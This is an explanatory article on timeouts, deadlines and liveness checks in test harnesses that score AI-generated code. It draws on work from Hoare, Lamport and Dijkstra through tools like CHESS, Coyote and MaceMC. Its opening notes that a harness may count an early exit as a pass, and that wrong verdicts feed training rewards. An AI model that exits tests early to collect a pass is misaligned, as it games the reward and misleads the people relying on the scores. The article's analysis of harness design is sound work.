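# Timeouts and early exits in test harnesses for machine-generated code

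## What a test harness can observe about a program that must finish

A test harness runs another program, called the code under test, and reports a verdict such as pass, fail or timed out. Programmers have long used harnesses on their own work. They now also use them on code written by AI models, where the verdict often goes straight into a benchmark score or the reward used to train a model, without a person reading it. Timeouts and early exits can both make the verdict misleading. A timeout occurs when the harness stops waiting for a program that has not finished, though the program may have been correct but slow. An early exit occurs when the test process ends before all the intended checks have run, which a poorly designed harness may count as a pass. Harnesses use timeouts because the program must finish, and watching it run can't always show whether it will.

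The word "harness" can also mean the long-running software around a model that manages the model's tools, its repository context and the feedback from execution, as it does in *LEGO-RL* (2026), a framework for training coding agents. A test harness is narrower because it judges code but does not help write it.

### From a process to a verdict

Suppose someone asks a model for a function that divides one whole number by another without using the built-in division operators, and the model writes this:

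```python
def divide(x, y):
    q, r = 0, x
    while y <= r:
        r = r - y
        q = q + 1
    return q, r
```

The function subtracts `y` from `r` until `r` is smaller than `y`, and counts the subtractions. For `divide(17, 5)`, `r` goes from 17 to 12, 7 and 2, and the function returns the quotient 3 and the remainder 2. Tony Hoare used the same loop in his 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* as his worked example of a program proof, with all variables restricted to nonnegative integers.

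If `y` is at least 1, the loop stops after a number of rounds equal to the quotient. If `y` is 0, each round subtracts nothing, so the condition `0 <= r` stays true and the function never returns. A caller might reasonably expect `divide(7, 0)` to raise an error at once, as Python's `divmod(7, 0)` does.

To test the function, a programmer writes a second file of assertions, statements that do nothing when a condition is true and raise an error when it is false:

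```python
from solution import divide

assert divide(17, 5) == (3, 2)
assert divide(4, 9) == (0, 4)
```

A bare harness for this file needs only a few lines:

```python
import subprocess, sys

result = subprocess.run([sys.executable, "test_divide.py"])
verdict = "pass" if result.returncode == 0 else "fail"
```

The harness runs the test in a separate process so that a crash in the code under test does not also crash the harness. The new process loads `divide`, calls it on the chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. If both assertions hold, Python reaches the end of the file and the process returns an exit status of 0 to the operating system. If one fails, Python prints an error message and the exit status is 1. The harness checks only this status, and a 0 is weak evidence that the assertions ran because it means success only by convention.

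Other harnesses read what the process prints. *Code-A1* (2026) trains one model to write code and another to write tests for it. It sends code and tests in batches to a sandbox (an isolated place to run untrusted programs) and collects the results from the printed output. The sandbox first runs known-correct code against the generated tests and discards any that are malformed or disagree with that code. It then runs the model's program against the remaining tests, which also provides the data for the training reward.

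A test verdict can be converted directly into a training reward. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) defines the standard reward for a program C as 1 if Exec(C, I) = O for every test input I with expected output O, and 0 otherwise, where Exec(C, I) is the output C produces on I. The paper adds that this reward is reliable only if the tests are complete and the expected outputs trustworthy. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a less strict reward that gives credit for passing any subset of the tests, since giving every failed attempt a zero leaves the model little to learn from. With either reward, a wrong verdict makes the model more likely to write the same kind of code again, whereas in a benchmark it would only distort one score.

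If a third line in the test file calls `divide(7, 0)`, the test process enters the loop and never leaves it. `subprocess.run`, as written above, waits for the process to end, so the harness hangs too and never assigns a value to `verdict`.

### Safety and liveness

A division function can fail by returning a wrong answer or by returning no answer. People who reason about programs have separated these two failures from early on. *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019) quotes a 1949 talk in which Alan Turing asked the person checking a routine to verify its results and then, as an extra step, to verify that the process ends. Turing suggested that the programmer help by naming a quantity that keeps decreasing until the machine stops. In `divide`, that quantity is `r`. When `y` is at least 1, `r` decreases every round and cannot fall below zero, so the loop must end. When `y` is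 0, `r` never changes, so the argument no longer holds.

Hoare's proof addresses only the wrong-answer complaint. He showed, with no condition on the inputs, that on completion x = r + y × q and r is smaller than y. His theorem therefore covers y = 0, even though no nonnegative r can be smaller than 0. The program never completes when y = 0, so a statement about what holds on completion cannot be false in that case. Hoare stated that every such theorem should be read with the proviso that the program "successfully terminates". A program that satisfies its specification under that proviso is partially correct, and it is totally correct if it also terminates. Partial correctness alone is easy to achieve, since a function whose whole body is `while True: pass` is partially correct for any specification.

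The more general terms, safety and liveness, come from Leslie Lamport's work on multiprocess programs, in which several processes run at once. Lamport (2024) recalls in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* that Robert Floyd had shown in 1967 how to prove partial correctness and termination for ordinary programs, but few multiprocess algorithms were supposed to terminate, so both notions had to be generalized. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) called a requirement that something will not happen a safety property, and a requirement that something must happen a liveness property. His first example of a safety property was partial correctness, which means that the program does not stop with a wrong output, and his first example of a liveness property was termination. "Safety" in this sense has nothing to do with harm. He took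 both names from the theory of Petri nets, a kind of diagram for concurrent systems.

In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) gave the definition of liveness that became standard, along with one for safety. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of program states, and a run that ends is treated as repeating its final state forever. A property P is the set of acceptable runs. Here σᵢ denotes the first i states of a run σ, α any finite sequence of states, and β any infinite sequence that might follow.

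A property P is a safety property if every execution σ that is not in P has a finite prefix σᵢ that no continuation β can extend to an execution in P.

P is a liveness property if: for every α there is a β such that αβ is in P.

When a program violates a safety property, it does so at an identifiable point, and nothing it does later can undo the violation. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite part of a run, because the required event may happen later.

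Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. To apply their construction to `divide(17, 5)`, let P be the set of runs that end with the right answer. The smallest safety property containing P is the set of runs that never end with a wrong answer. It includes the endless runs, because at every moment of an endless run the right answer could still follow. The liveness property contains every run except those that are in this larger set but not in P. The excluded runs are exactly the endless ones, so the liveness property is the set of runs that end. Its intersection with the safety property is P. Total correctness therefore combines the safety property that any answer given is right with the liveness property that an answer is given.

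### What a finite run settles

A harness observes only the beginning of a run. In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) call a finite beginning definitive for a property if every infinite continuation of it has the property. Such a beginning confirms the property, and one that is definitive for the property's negation refutes it. After any other beginning, the property may still hold or fail.

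Partial correctness is a safety property, so a single finite run can refute it permanently. If the model had written `y < r` where the loop needs `y <= r`, `divide(10, 5)` would return a quotient of 1 and a remainder of 5, which is wrong because the remainder must be smaller than the divisor. A run that ends with a correct output shows both partial correctness and termination for that input, but it doesn't show that the program is correct on other inputs. Dijkstra (1970) remarked in *Notes on Structured Programming* that tests can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. His example was a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. It has 2⁵⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years.

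The difficulty Dijkstra described is that a tester cannot run a program on every input. Termination adds another difficulty, even for a single input. If `divide(17, 5)` returns, the run confirms that it terminates on that input, but no run can show that a call will never return. For example, `divide(10**12, 1)` needs a trillion rounds and, at ten million rounds a second, would return after about 28 hours, while `divide(7, 0)` will never return. After a minute, or a day, the harness has the same evidence for both: a live process that has printed nothing and has no exit status. Waiting longer would resolve the uncertainty only for `divide(10**12, 1)`, when it returned.

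Some programs should never end. For example, a server might read pairs of numbers forever and reply to each with the result of `divide`, under the requirement that it eventually answers every request. Alpern and Schneider list this requirement, guaranteed service, as an example of liveness. Amjad and colleagues argue that any finite run can be continued with requests and no answers, which violates the requirement, or with answers forever, which satisfies it. No finite run can therefore show whether the server meets the requirement, so they conclude that a run-time monitor, a program that watches a run and gives verdicts as it goes, is of no use for this property.

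| Requirement | Kind | Can a finite run confirm it? | Can a finite run refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `divide(17, 5)` does not return a wrong answer | safety | only by ending with the right answer | yes, by returning a wrong one |
| `divide(17, 5)` returns | liveness | yes, by returning | no |
| the server eventually answers every request | liveness | no | no |

Both lower rows are liveness properties, so the label "liveness" alone is not enough to determine whether a test can ever succeed. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, makes the same distinction between "eventually p", which a finite observation can confirm, and "infinitely often p", for which a monitor may never reach a verdict.

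Anyone who reads `divide`, rather than only watching it run, can prove that `divide(7, 0)` never returns, because the loop condition depends only on `y` and `r`, and neither changes. The definitions above ignore such knowledge because β ranges over every conceivable continuation, including those the code could not produce. Bollig makes this assumption explicit for classical monitoring, which treats the system as a complete black box that might do anything next. Dijkstra thought it was a mistake to treat programs as black boxes, and that convincing evidence of correctness had to come from a program's structure. A harness for machine-generated code can seldom rely on that structure, because it has to give a verdict on whatever program it receives, and no procedure can decide for every program whether it will stop.

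Bollig's monitor can output true, false or a question mark, but the all-or-nothing reward has no equivalent of the question mark. The reward's formula compares Exec(C, I) with the expected output, and for `divide(7, 0)` there is no Exec(C, I) to compare. Hoare had already listed an operating system's time limit, along with the infinite loop, among the reasons a program may fail to terminate. He thought infinite loops were worth ruling out by proof. For the other limits, he preferred to prove the result conditionally and rely on the machine for a warning if it had to abandon the run. A person can follow up on a warning, but a training run needs a number for every program, so the harness replaces "eventually" with a deadline and scores whatever has happened by then.

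## What is lost when "eventually" becomes "within a deadline"

Python's `subprocess.run` accepts a time limit, so an extra argument and an exception handler are enough to keep the bare harness from hanging:

```python
try:
    result = subprocess.run([sys.executable, "test_divide.py"], timeout=10)
    verdict = "pass" if result.returncode == 0 else "fail"
except subprocess.TimeoutExpired:
    verdict = "timed out"
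```

After ten seconds Python kills the test process and raises `TimeoutExpired`, so `verdict` receives a value even if the test calls `divide(7, 0)`. But the programmer wanted the test to finish eventually, and the harness now checks whether it finishes within ten seconds.

### From "eventually p" to "p within T"

Write a run σ as a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and let p be a condition that is true or false in each state, such as "`divide` has returned". In temporal logic, a notation for statements about runs, F p means "eventually p" and F≤T p means "p within T steps":

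σ satisfies F p if p is true in sᵢ for some i ≥ 0.

σ satisfies F≤T p if p is true in sᵢ for some i with 0 ≤ i ≤ T.

The second formula expresses bounded liveness, a liveness property with a deadline. `divide(17, 5)` returns after three rounds of the loop, so if each round counts as one step, it satisfies the formula for T = 3 and violates it for T = 2.

Adding T produces a safety property. If a run σ violates F≤T p, then p is false in every state from s₀ to state T. Any run that starts with these T + 1 states also violates F≤T p, whatever continuation β follows them. The violation therefore has a finite prefix that no continuation can repair, as Alpern and Schneider require of a safety property. The bad event is the clock passing T before p has become true. The argument fails for plain F p, because β could begin with a state in which p is true.

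A harness's timer is a countdown like the one in *Taming Large Bounds in Synthesis from Bounded-Liveness Specifications*, where Heim and Dimitrova apply the same reasoning to generate controllers automatically from requirements with deadlines. The requirement "a within 50 steps" is met if a is true now or if "a within 49 steps" holds at the next step. The number falls by one at each step, and if it reaches zero while a is still false, the system enters an unsafe state and has lost.

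Bounded liveness, despite its name, is a safety property and not a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider observed that the only property that is both is the one every run satisfies, and F≤T p excludes some runs. They also observed that the intersection of two safety properties is a safety property. "The right answer within T" combines "no wrong answer" with "an answer within T", so for any one input the harness can settle the whole requirement by time T.

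All this assumes that the clock reaches T. *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) traces the safety-like behaviour of deadlines to the progress of time, and defines safety relative to conditions such as this one. The condition can fail in practice if a harness measures only the processor time that the code under test uses. Code waiting for keyboard input that never comes uses almost none, so the deadline never arrives. Elapsed time, usually called wall-clock time, advances whatever the program does.

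### Slow programs, untested inputs and different machines

Every run that satisfies F≤T p also satisfies F p, but some runs satisfy only F p. At ten million rounds a second, `divide(110_000_000, 1)` needs 11 seconds. The function is correct on this input, and Turing's decreasing quantity proves that it will return, but the harness stops it at 10 seconds. If the harness then scores the run as a failure, the result is a false fail under the original requirement. Raising the deadline to 12 seconds would let this call finish, but the harness would still stop `divide(130_000_000, 1)`, which needs 13 seconds.

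A program can also meet the deadline on every tested input and still hang on another. The two assertions in `test_divide.py` finish far inside ten seconds, but neither uses a zero or negative divisor, and the loop runs forever on both. With `divide(17, -5)`, `r` goes from 17 to 22 to 27 and never falls below −5. The deadline makes this gap easier to overlook, because a harness with a timeout appears to have checked for hangs. It did not create the gap, since Dijkstra's point about untested inputs applies equally to wrong answers.

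A wall-clock deadline also makes the verdict depend on the machine. A computer that runs twenty million rounds a second finishes `divide(110_000_000, 1)` in 5.5 seconds, and the same code passes. Other work on the same computer can change the result too. A deadline of 100 million rounds would give the same verdict everywhere, but the harness would have to count the rounds, which it can't do with a clock alone.

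### Every request answered, no common deadline

A longer deadline will eventually accommodate any single call that returns. For a program that handles an endless series of requests, there may be no deadline that accommodates them all. Suppose a model writes a division server that rereads its whole log before each answer:

```python
log = []

def serve(x, y):
    log.append((x, y))
    for entry in log:
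        check(entry)      # one tick per entry
    return divide(x, y)
```

Assume that divisors are positive, that `check` takes one clock tick and that everything else takes no time. The n-th request then takes n ticks. Every request eventually gets an answer, but with a deadline of 1,000 ticks per request, request 1,001 is late. Raising the deadline to a million ticks only moves the first late answer to request 1,000,001.

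The two requirements differ in the order of their quantifiers. "Every request is eventually answered" means that for every n there is a T such that the n-th answer comes within T ticks. "There is a deadline that every answer meets" means that there is a T such that, for every n, the n-th answer comes within T ticks. The server meets the first requirement with T = n but fails the second, because request T + 1 misses any deadline T. A harness that sent 100 requests with a deadline of 1,000 ticks would still pass the server, because all 100 answers would arrive within 100 ticks.

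Alur and Henzinger's *Finitary Fairness* describes the same pattern in a scheduler that shares one processor between two tasks, l and r. The schedule l r l l r l l l r … is fair, since both tasks run infinitely often, but r waits longer each time. A schedule is k-bounded if neither task ever runs more than k times in a row, and bounded if it is k-bounded for some k. Being bounded for some unnamed k is still a liveness property, because any finite sequence of scheduling decisions can continue as a bounded schedule. Testing can therefore refute a particular T but not the claim that some T exists, since a server that has taken 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100 ticks might never take longer than 100.

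| Requirement on the server | Does the server meet it? | Can a finite run refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| every request is eventually answered | yes | no |
| some deadline covers every request | no | no |
| every answer comes within 1,000 ticks | no | yes, at request 1,001 |

The requirement in the middle row is close to what people usually have in mind. *From Liveness to Promptness*, by Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi, notes that designers who write "eventually" tend to mean "within k steps" for some k they don't know, and often find a system unacceptable if nobody can bound the wait. The paper therefore adds a "prompt eventually" to temporal logic, which a system satisfies if a single k works for all its runs.

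Their example of a system that is not prompt is a three-state machine that starts on, may switch off once for a single step, and then stays on forever. In every run the machine is eventually on for good, but the interruption can come after any number of steps, so no single k covers all the runs. For one event in one run, promptness adds nothing to "eventually", because any event that happens does so after a finite wait. Promptness is a property of the whole system, whereas a harness observes one run at a time.

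Kupferman and colleagues check promptness by analysing the system's states and transitions. They divide each run into alternating red and green blocks and require every awaited event to occur within two blocks. If no block is longer than k steps, no wait is longer than 2k. In a finite system, the limit on block length follows from an argument about repeated states. Checking promptness is in theory little harder than checking ordinary temporal logic, because both are in the same complexity class.

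Real computers have finite memory, so the division server would run out of room for its log before its waits grew without limit. Finite memory even gives a complete deadline for a simple event such as returning. If a run takes more steps than the system has states, it has visited some state twice and could repeat that cycle forever. So if every run of a system returns, each must do so within that number of steps. This deadline is impractical, though, because a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits.

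A harness could also record the waits instead of reducing them to a verdict. In *Quantitative Safety and Liveness*, Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç treat the longest response time in a run as a quantity and ask what an observer can conclude about it. After 100 requests to the division server, the observer knows that the longest response time is at least 100 ticks and can reject any limit below that. But no finite observation can reject any claim about the long-run average, because later requests can always pull it up or down. For the division server, the average over the first n requests is (n + 1)/2, which grows without limit even though every request gets an answer.

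### Whether users want deadlines anyway

These losses matter because knowing that a program eventually terminates is useful even without a limit on its running time. In *Liveness*, a session of his online tutorial, Lamport considers the objection that a program known to terminate might still take a billion years. He answers that terminating "within a billion years" is a safety property, and that modelling real time precisely is too much work for most applications. Proving termination is a compromise between checking only the outputs and calculating the running time. A failed proof is also informative, since an algorithm that never terminates won't terminate within a billion years either.

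Dijkstra (1987), in *Position paper on "fairness"*, argued that a promise with no time limit can be empty. He considered a loop that at each turn either prints 0 and continues or prints 1 and stops, in a language that guarantees it will eventually print 1. An implementer could supply a version that prints only zeros. The implementer would know that this breaks the contract, but no customer could prove it by experiment, because a 1 could still follow any number of zeros. Dijkstra called such an obligation void and concluded that fairness, the requirement that the scheduler eventually choose the second option, "can be ignored with impunity".

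More experiments would not help the customer. *Satisfaction up to Liveness* (Ultes-Nitsche, 2000) shows that even someone who observed all of a system's finite behaviours could not tell whether it satisfies a property fully or only "up to liveness", a weaker relation that differs from full satisfaction only on liveness properties. In Dijkstra's example, a loop that always ends with a 1 and a loop that may also print zeros forever can begin with the same finite outputs.

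Schneider and Lamport (1988), in *Another Position Paper on Fairness*, replied that the same reasoning would make termination a meaningless requirement, because no finite observation can refute it either. Lamport had also written a parody, *EWD 1013*, which repeats Dijkstra's text with "fairness" replaced by "termination". The reply is convincing about requirements. A customer who could read the zeros-only program would see that it has no way to stop, and that would be evidence of a breach. But Dijkstra's argument does apply to a harness, which can only run the program and wait.

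The argument that users want deadlines rather than "eventually" is right when the deadline comes from the requirement. Heim and Dimitrova give the example of an office door that must be locked at night, unlocked otherwise, and eventually open if there is a fire. If a fire starts at midnight, a controller that opens the door in the morning satisfies this specification. The people inside need the door to open within some time T, so that is the real requirement, and a door that opens one second late is faulty. Testing against T then loses nothing on the tested run, as long as the test uses the hardware that will control the door.

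Users may well want a deadline, but one chosen to fit the harness's computing budget isn't necessarily the one they want. A person who asks a model for a division function may say nothing about time. The harness's builder sets the ten-second limit because there are many programs to score and limited computing time. A call that takes 11 seconds then fails, even though it violates nothing in the request. The error can also go the other way, since a user who needs an answer within a tenth of a second can get a function that took nine seconds and passed.

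Choosing the right deadline in advance is hard even for a careful author. Kupferman and colleagues point out that the bound may depend on a system that does not exist yet, or may change when the system changes, which is why designers write "eventually". Developers of harnesses for generated code likewise set T before the model has written the program. The exact moment of a timeout in a test harness can decide whether correct code passes. In systems that use timeouts to recover from lost messages, by contrast, Lamport observes that it generally affects performance but not correctness.

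### What waiting longer can establish

No algorithm can calculate, for every program, a deadline from the program's text after which further waiting is pointless. If one could, running each program until its deadline would show whether it halts, which is an undecidable problem.

Such a deadline does exist for small enough programs, though finding it can take enormous effort. A Turing machine is a minimal model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a group of rules for each of its states. S(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any machine with n states and two symbols that starts on a blank tape and eventually halts. Any such machine that runs for more than S(n) steps will never halt. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proved that S(5) is 47,176,870. At ten million steps a second, a deadline of about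 five seconds is therefore enough to tell every hanging five-state machine from every slow one.

Waiting alone could not have produced that number. In 1983, a competition in Dortmund produced a five-state machine that halts after 134,467 steps, the longest run then known. A deadline based on that record would have cut off the machine that Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found in 1989, which runs about 350 times longer before it halts. For the next 35 years, nobody knew whether another machine would halt after an even longer run. Blanchard and colleagues settled the question by proving, for each of 181,385,789 machines, whether it halts, and the proof assistant Coq checked every step. One of the machines behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it enters a permanent loop, so a harness that checked for repetition would have found none in any practical amount of time.

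For six-state machines, S(6) is larger than 2↑↑↑5, a number built by repeating the operation of stacking powers of 2, and no computer could run a program for that long. Larger machines are also harder to analyze mathematically. One 25-state machine halts only if Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is false. Anyone who knew S(25) could in principle settle the conjecture by running that machine for S(25) steps and checking whether it had halted.

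A harness author could settle for a deadline that is right most of the time. Calude and Stay's *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* appears to offer one. It shows how to compute, for any k, a time T such that a random N-bit program still running at T has a probability below 2⁻ᵏ of ever halting. For k = 10, that is less than one in a thousand.

Calude and Stay's result assumes a computable probability distribution over all possible running times, which they call crucial. Under any such distribution, very long times have little total probability, and their proof picks T so that the probability of running longer than T is small enough. The assurance is therefore only as good as the assumed distribution. The result also concerns programs that are random strings of bits, whereas a model writes code in response to a request, so only measurement can show how many of the model's unfinished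 programs would have finished given more time.

They support the assumption with a second result that does not depend on it. A program together with a step counter describes the time at which the program halts, so a short program can halt only at times that have a short description. Most large numbers have no short description. Once an N-bit program has run for 2^(2N + 2c + 1) steps, where c is a small constant that depends on the machine, the times at which it can still halt become ever rarer among all later times. Programs can still halt at rare times, though. For example, `divide(10**12, 1)` finishes after exactly a trillion rounds, a large number with a very short description.

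The threshold is also far too high to use. The text of `divide` has about 100 characters, or 800 bits at eight bits each. With N = 800 as a rough illustration, the threshold exceeds 10⁴⁸¹ steps. Calude and Stay acknowledge that such computations are hopeless for programs of interesting length. They add that the choice of machine matters, because a contrived one could give a hard program a very short code or take an enormous number of steps to simulate each ordinary one. They recommend "honest" machines, which count neither too many nor too few steps for the work done.

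Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, show how much the programming language can matter. For Turing machines whose tape has an end, an algorithm can decide halting for a share of machines that approaches 100 percent as the number of states grows, mainly because most of these machines soon run off the end of the tape. That argument does not apply to machines whose tape is endless in both directions. They also ask how long one must wait until all but a given fraction of the halting programs up to a given size have halted. Their answer assumes no distribution over running times and uses the busy beaver function, the same kind of function as S(n), which no algorithm can compute for every n.

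## Testing progress in programs that are not meant to end

A test of `divide` can wait for the function to return, but a test of a division server can't wait for the server to finish, because it should keep answering requests until someone shuts it down. Bingham and Greenstreet, in *Response property checking via distributed state space exploration*, call this kind of requirement a response property. It holds if, whenever the program reaches a state where p holds, it later reaches one where q holds. For the server, p is "a request has arrived" and q is "that request has its answer". Adding a deadline gives bounded response, in which q must follow each p within k seconds or steps. Each request has its own time limit, so the server can meet this requirement while running forever.

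A request can go unanswered for several reasons, and a test that catches one of them may miss the others.

### Two threads and two locks

Suppose a model writes a division server with two threads, A and B, which run at the same time and answer separate streams of requests. A thread needs both the log and the output channel to answer a request. Each has its own lock, which only one thread can hold at a time.

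```python
def worker(first, second, requests):
    for x, y in requests:
        first.acquire()
        second.acquire()
        reply(divide(x, y))
        second.release()
        first.release()
```

Thread A takes the log lock first, and thread B takes the output lock first. If both take their first lock before either takes its second, A waits for the output lock while B waits for the log lock. Neither releases the lock it holds, so the threads are deadlocked and neither can continue.

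A common repair replaces the two `acquire` lines with a loop that gives up the first lock if the second is taken:

```python
        while True:
            first.acquire()
            if second.acquire(blocking=False):
                break
            first.release()
```

With `blocking=False`, `acquire` returns at once whether or not it got the lock. No thread now waits while holding a lock, so the deadlock is gone. But the threads can still move in lockstep, each taking its first lock, finding the other taken, releasing its own, and starting again. This is a livelock, in which the threads keep running but make no progress.

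Starvation occurs when one thread makes no progress while others do. Each time thread A takes the log lock, thread B might take the output lock, find the log lock taken, and release the output lock just before A tries to take it. A then completes its request and moves on to the next, while B runs in every round without completing a request.

A scheduler decides which thread runs next, and it is fair if it keeps giving every thread a turn. Suppose A takes the log lock and an unfair scheduler never runs it again. B will then keep trying to take the lock and failing, even though A could continue at any moment. Musuvathi, Qadeer and colleagues point out in *Finding and Reproducing Heisenbugs in Concurrent Programs* that many programs rely on a fair scheduler. They think failures under unfair schedules don't interest users, who would consider such schedules impossible or unlikely.

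| Run of the server | Does A take steps? | Does B take steps? | Who gets answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| deadlock | no, it is blocked | no, it is blocked | nobody |
| livelock | yes | yes | nobody |
| starvation of B | yes | yes | only A's clients |
| unfair schedule | no, though it could | yes | nobody |

*Liveness by Invisible Invariants* (Fang, McMillan and colleagues, 2006) splits the response requirement into livelock freedom and bounded overtaking. Livelock freedom means that if any process is waiting, some process is eventually served. Bounded overtaking means that others can be served at most b times while one process waits. Together they guarantee that every waiting process is eventually served. Bounded overtaking is a safety property, so with b = 10 a harness could fail the server as soon as it answers process A for the eleventh time during a single wait by process B.

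Fang and colleagues also measure deadlines in rounds, which their monitor counts. A round ends once every process has had a chance to take a step, so if the scheduler runs only B for a million steps while A could run, no round ends and the delay does not count toward the deadline. In the livelock above, the two threads take six steps per cycle, which is three rounds if they alternate, so a limit of 30 rounds expires after ten cycles. Fang and colleagues use the monitor in proofs, but a harness that controlled the scheduler could count rounds in the same way.

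### Idle watchdogs

An idle watchdog is a timer that the harness resets whenever the program shows activity, such as a line of output, a network message or use of the processor. If the timer reaches its limit, say ten seconds, the harness stops the program and marks the run as failed. This catches the deadlock in the original server, because both threads sleep and all activity stops.

The watchdog wrongly rejects programs that are legitimately silent, such as a server with no requests to handle. A harness can avoid that error by running the timer only while a request is pending. But if it counts only output as activity, it will still fail a server that spends 11 seconds on `divide(110_000_000, 1)` without producing any output.

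The watchdog misses a livelocked program because the program stays busy. The repaired server uses the processor constantly while it livelocks, and if it logs each failed attempt, it also produces output constantly. In *Life, Death, and the Critical Transition*, Killian, Anderson and colleagues found the same pattern in their own network protocol. After an old packet arrived out of order, the sender and receiver had different records of which connection was open. The sender kept retransmitting packet 6002, and the receiver kept ignoring it and acknowledging connection 2001. A watchdog on network traffic would have passed this run however long it lasted.

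Resetting the timer only when the server sends an answer would catch the livelock but miss the starvation of B, since A's answers would keep resetting the timer. A separate timer for each request would catch both, and the harness would then be testing bounded response.

Some tools recognise a deadlock without waiting. CHESS, which Musuvathi and colleagues built at Microsoft, schedules a program's threads itself. When a thread tries to acquire a lock, CHESS first makes the non-blocking version of the call. If that fails, it moves the thread from the runnable list to the waiting list. An empty runnable list means a deadlock. The list can be wrong if something outside the test briefly holds a lock, so CHESS retries the blocked threads before reporting. The check also works only when every thread is stuck. If the division server had a third thread that printed the time every second, CHESS would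 miss a deadlock between A and B because the runnable list would never be empty.

A nightly test of a Microsoft concurrency library ran for many months without a failure, then one night failed to terminate. The test finished successfully every time it was rerun under the ordinary scheduler. CHESS tried different orderings of the threads and found a deadlock in just over twenty seconds, on roughly the 6,737th ordering. An ordinary harness could have rerun the test for months without a second timeout.

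### Counting steps in a waiting state

Coyote, Microsoft's tool for testing concurrent C# programs, also controls the scheduler, and the tester specifies when the program still has to make progress. Microsoft's *Writing program specifications* gives the example of a storage system that should keep three copies of its data. A monitor, which receives notices from the program but cannot influence it, is "hot" while there are fewer than three copies and "cold" otherwise. The system may lose a copy, but it is an error if the monitor stays hot forever.

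Coyote keeps a count called the temperature, which rises while the run stays hot and returns to zero when the monitor turns cold. According to Microsoft's *Find liveness bugs effectively*, the tester supplies an expected run length of N steps, and Coyote reports a liveness bug if a run stays hot for more than 5N steps. Under a fair scheduler, a run can last up to 10N steps. With N = 200, the run must stay hot for more than 1,000 steps before Coyote reports a bug, and it can last at most 2,000. So if a request arrives after step 1,000 and the server never answers it, the run can end before Coyote reports the bug.

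The monitor can miss a real bug or report a false one. If the division server's monitor turns cold at every answer, answers to client A will hide the fact that client B never gets one. If the monitor stays hot while any request is pending, it may never turn cold on a busy server with overlapping requests, and Coyote will report a bug even though every client gets an answer. A monitor that follows one chosen request avoids both problems.

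Even with a good monitor, the threshold can be badly wrong. Mudduluru, Deligiannis and colleagues tested this method in *Lasso Detection using Partial-State Caching* on Azure Storage vNext, a production system that repairs lost copies in the way described above. The system had a real bug. If a storage node sent a status report and then failed, the manager could process the report after noticing the failure, conclude that all copies were present and never start the repair. With a threshold of 250 hot steps, the method reported a bug in 89 percent of 10,000 runs. But in about 82 percent of the runs, the program had never reached the faulty code and the repair was still in progress. Raising the threshold to 450 still left more than 80 percent false reports.

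The same method can miss a livelock, because a random scheduler tends to break the lockstep. In the repaired server, if A releases its lock before B tries to take it, B gets both locks and answers. If each attempt to take a lock and each release counts as one step, and the scheduler picks A or B with equal probability, the chance that neither thread has obtained both locks is about 1 in 800 after 50 steps and about 1 in 70 trillion after 250. Mudduluru and colleagues tested a similar program, in which two processes compete for two shared objects and retry after each failure, and never found the livelock with a threshold of 50.

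A livelock that a random scheduler escapes easily can still be a bug, because real schedulers do not choose threads at random. Two threads running the same code on similar processor cores may stay in step for much longer than they would under random scheduling, and a test that uses random scheduling provides little evidence of how often this will happen.

### Telling slow runs from dead ones

Killian and colleagues built their 2007 tool, MaceMC, after three years of running a peer-to-peer network whose nodes occasionally could not rejoin after a restart. They wanted to test that all nodes eventually form a ring. To catch the same failure with a safety property, they would have had to describe the bad state, which they could not do without already knowing the bug.

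They divide states into three kinds. In a live state, the desired condition holds. In a transient state, it does not hold, but some continuation reaches a live state. In a dead state, no continuation reaches a live state. The deadlocked division server is in a dead state. The livelocked one passes only through transient states, because a different ordering of the threads could always produce an answer.

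MaceMC first tries every ordering of events up to a small depth, since many bugs need an unusual order of events early on. Exhaustive search cannot go beyond about 25 to 30 events, and in the peer-to-peer network no run had reached a live state after 50. MaceMC therefore continues from each state at the edge of this search with a long random run, and flags the run if it ends without reaching a live state. To choose the length, Killian and colleagues measured how long runs of four systems normally took to reach a live state. All the sampled runs did so within 10,000 steps, so a run that had not done so after 80,000 was probably never going to.

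"Probably dead" is still a guess, so MaceMC checks it by picking a state along the failed run and starting up to k new random runs from there. If any of them reaches a live state, the chosen state was transient. If none does, MaceMC treats it as dead. MaceMC doubles the position until it finds a state that seems dead, then repeatedly halves the remaining interval to locate the "critical transition", the step after which recovery is no longer possible. If the first half of the run contains no dead state, MaceMC reports that the run may have been too short, and the programmer should raise the limit.

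The method found 52 bugs in four systems. Of these, 31 violated liveness properties and 21 violated safety properties. Killian and colleagues observed no false reports among the liveness violations, though a person had to verify each one. With k set to 20 new runs per state, MaceMC sometimes placed the critical transition up to two steps too early, because a state was nearly dead and none of the 20 runs happened to recover. With 60 runs, they saw no such errors.

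Sometimes MaceMC could not tell whether it had waited long enough, and the person had to decide. This happened in one run of Chord, another peer-to-peer system. The log showed that the nodes had finished joining by step 11 and had spent the following tens of thousands of steps on routine maintenance. Killian and colleagues judged that nothing more would happen, and found that one node had updated its link to the node before it but not its link to the node after it.

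MaceMC can wrongly reject a system that needs one very unlikely sequence of events to recover. It can also wrongly accept a system that could always make progress but never does, such as a job scheduler that could balance the load between two servers at any time but keeps sending jobs to the same one. The livelocked division server is another example.

### Looking for a repeated state

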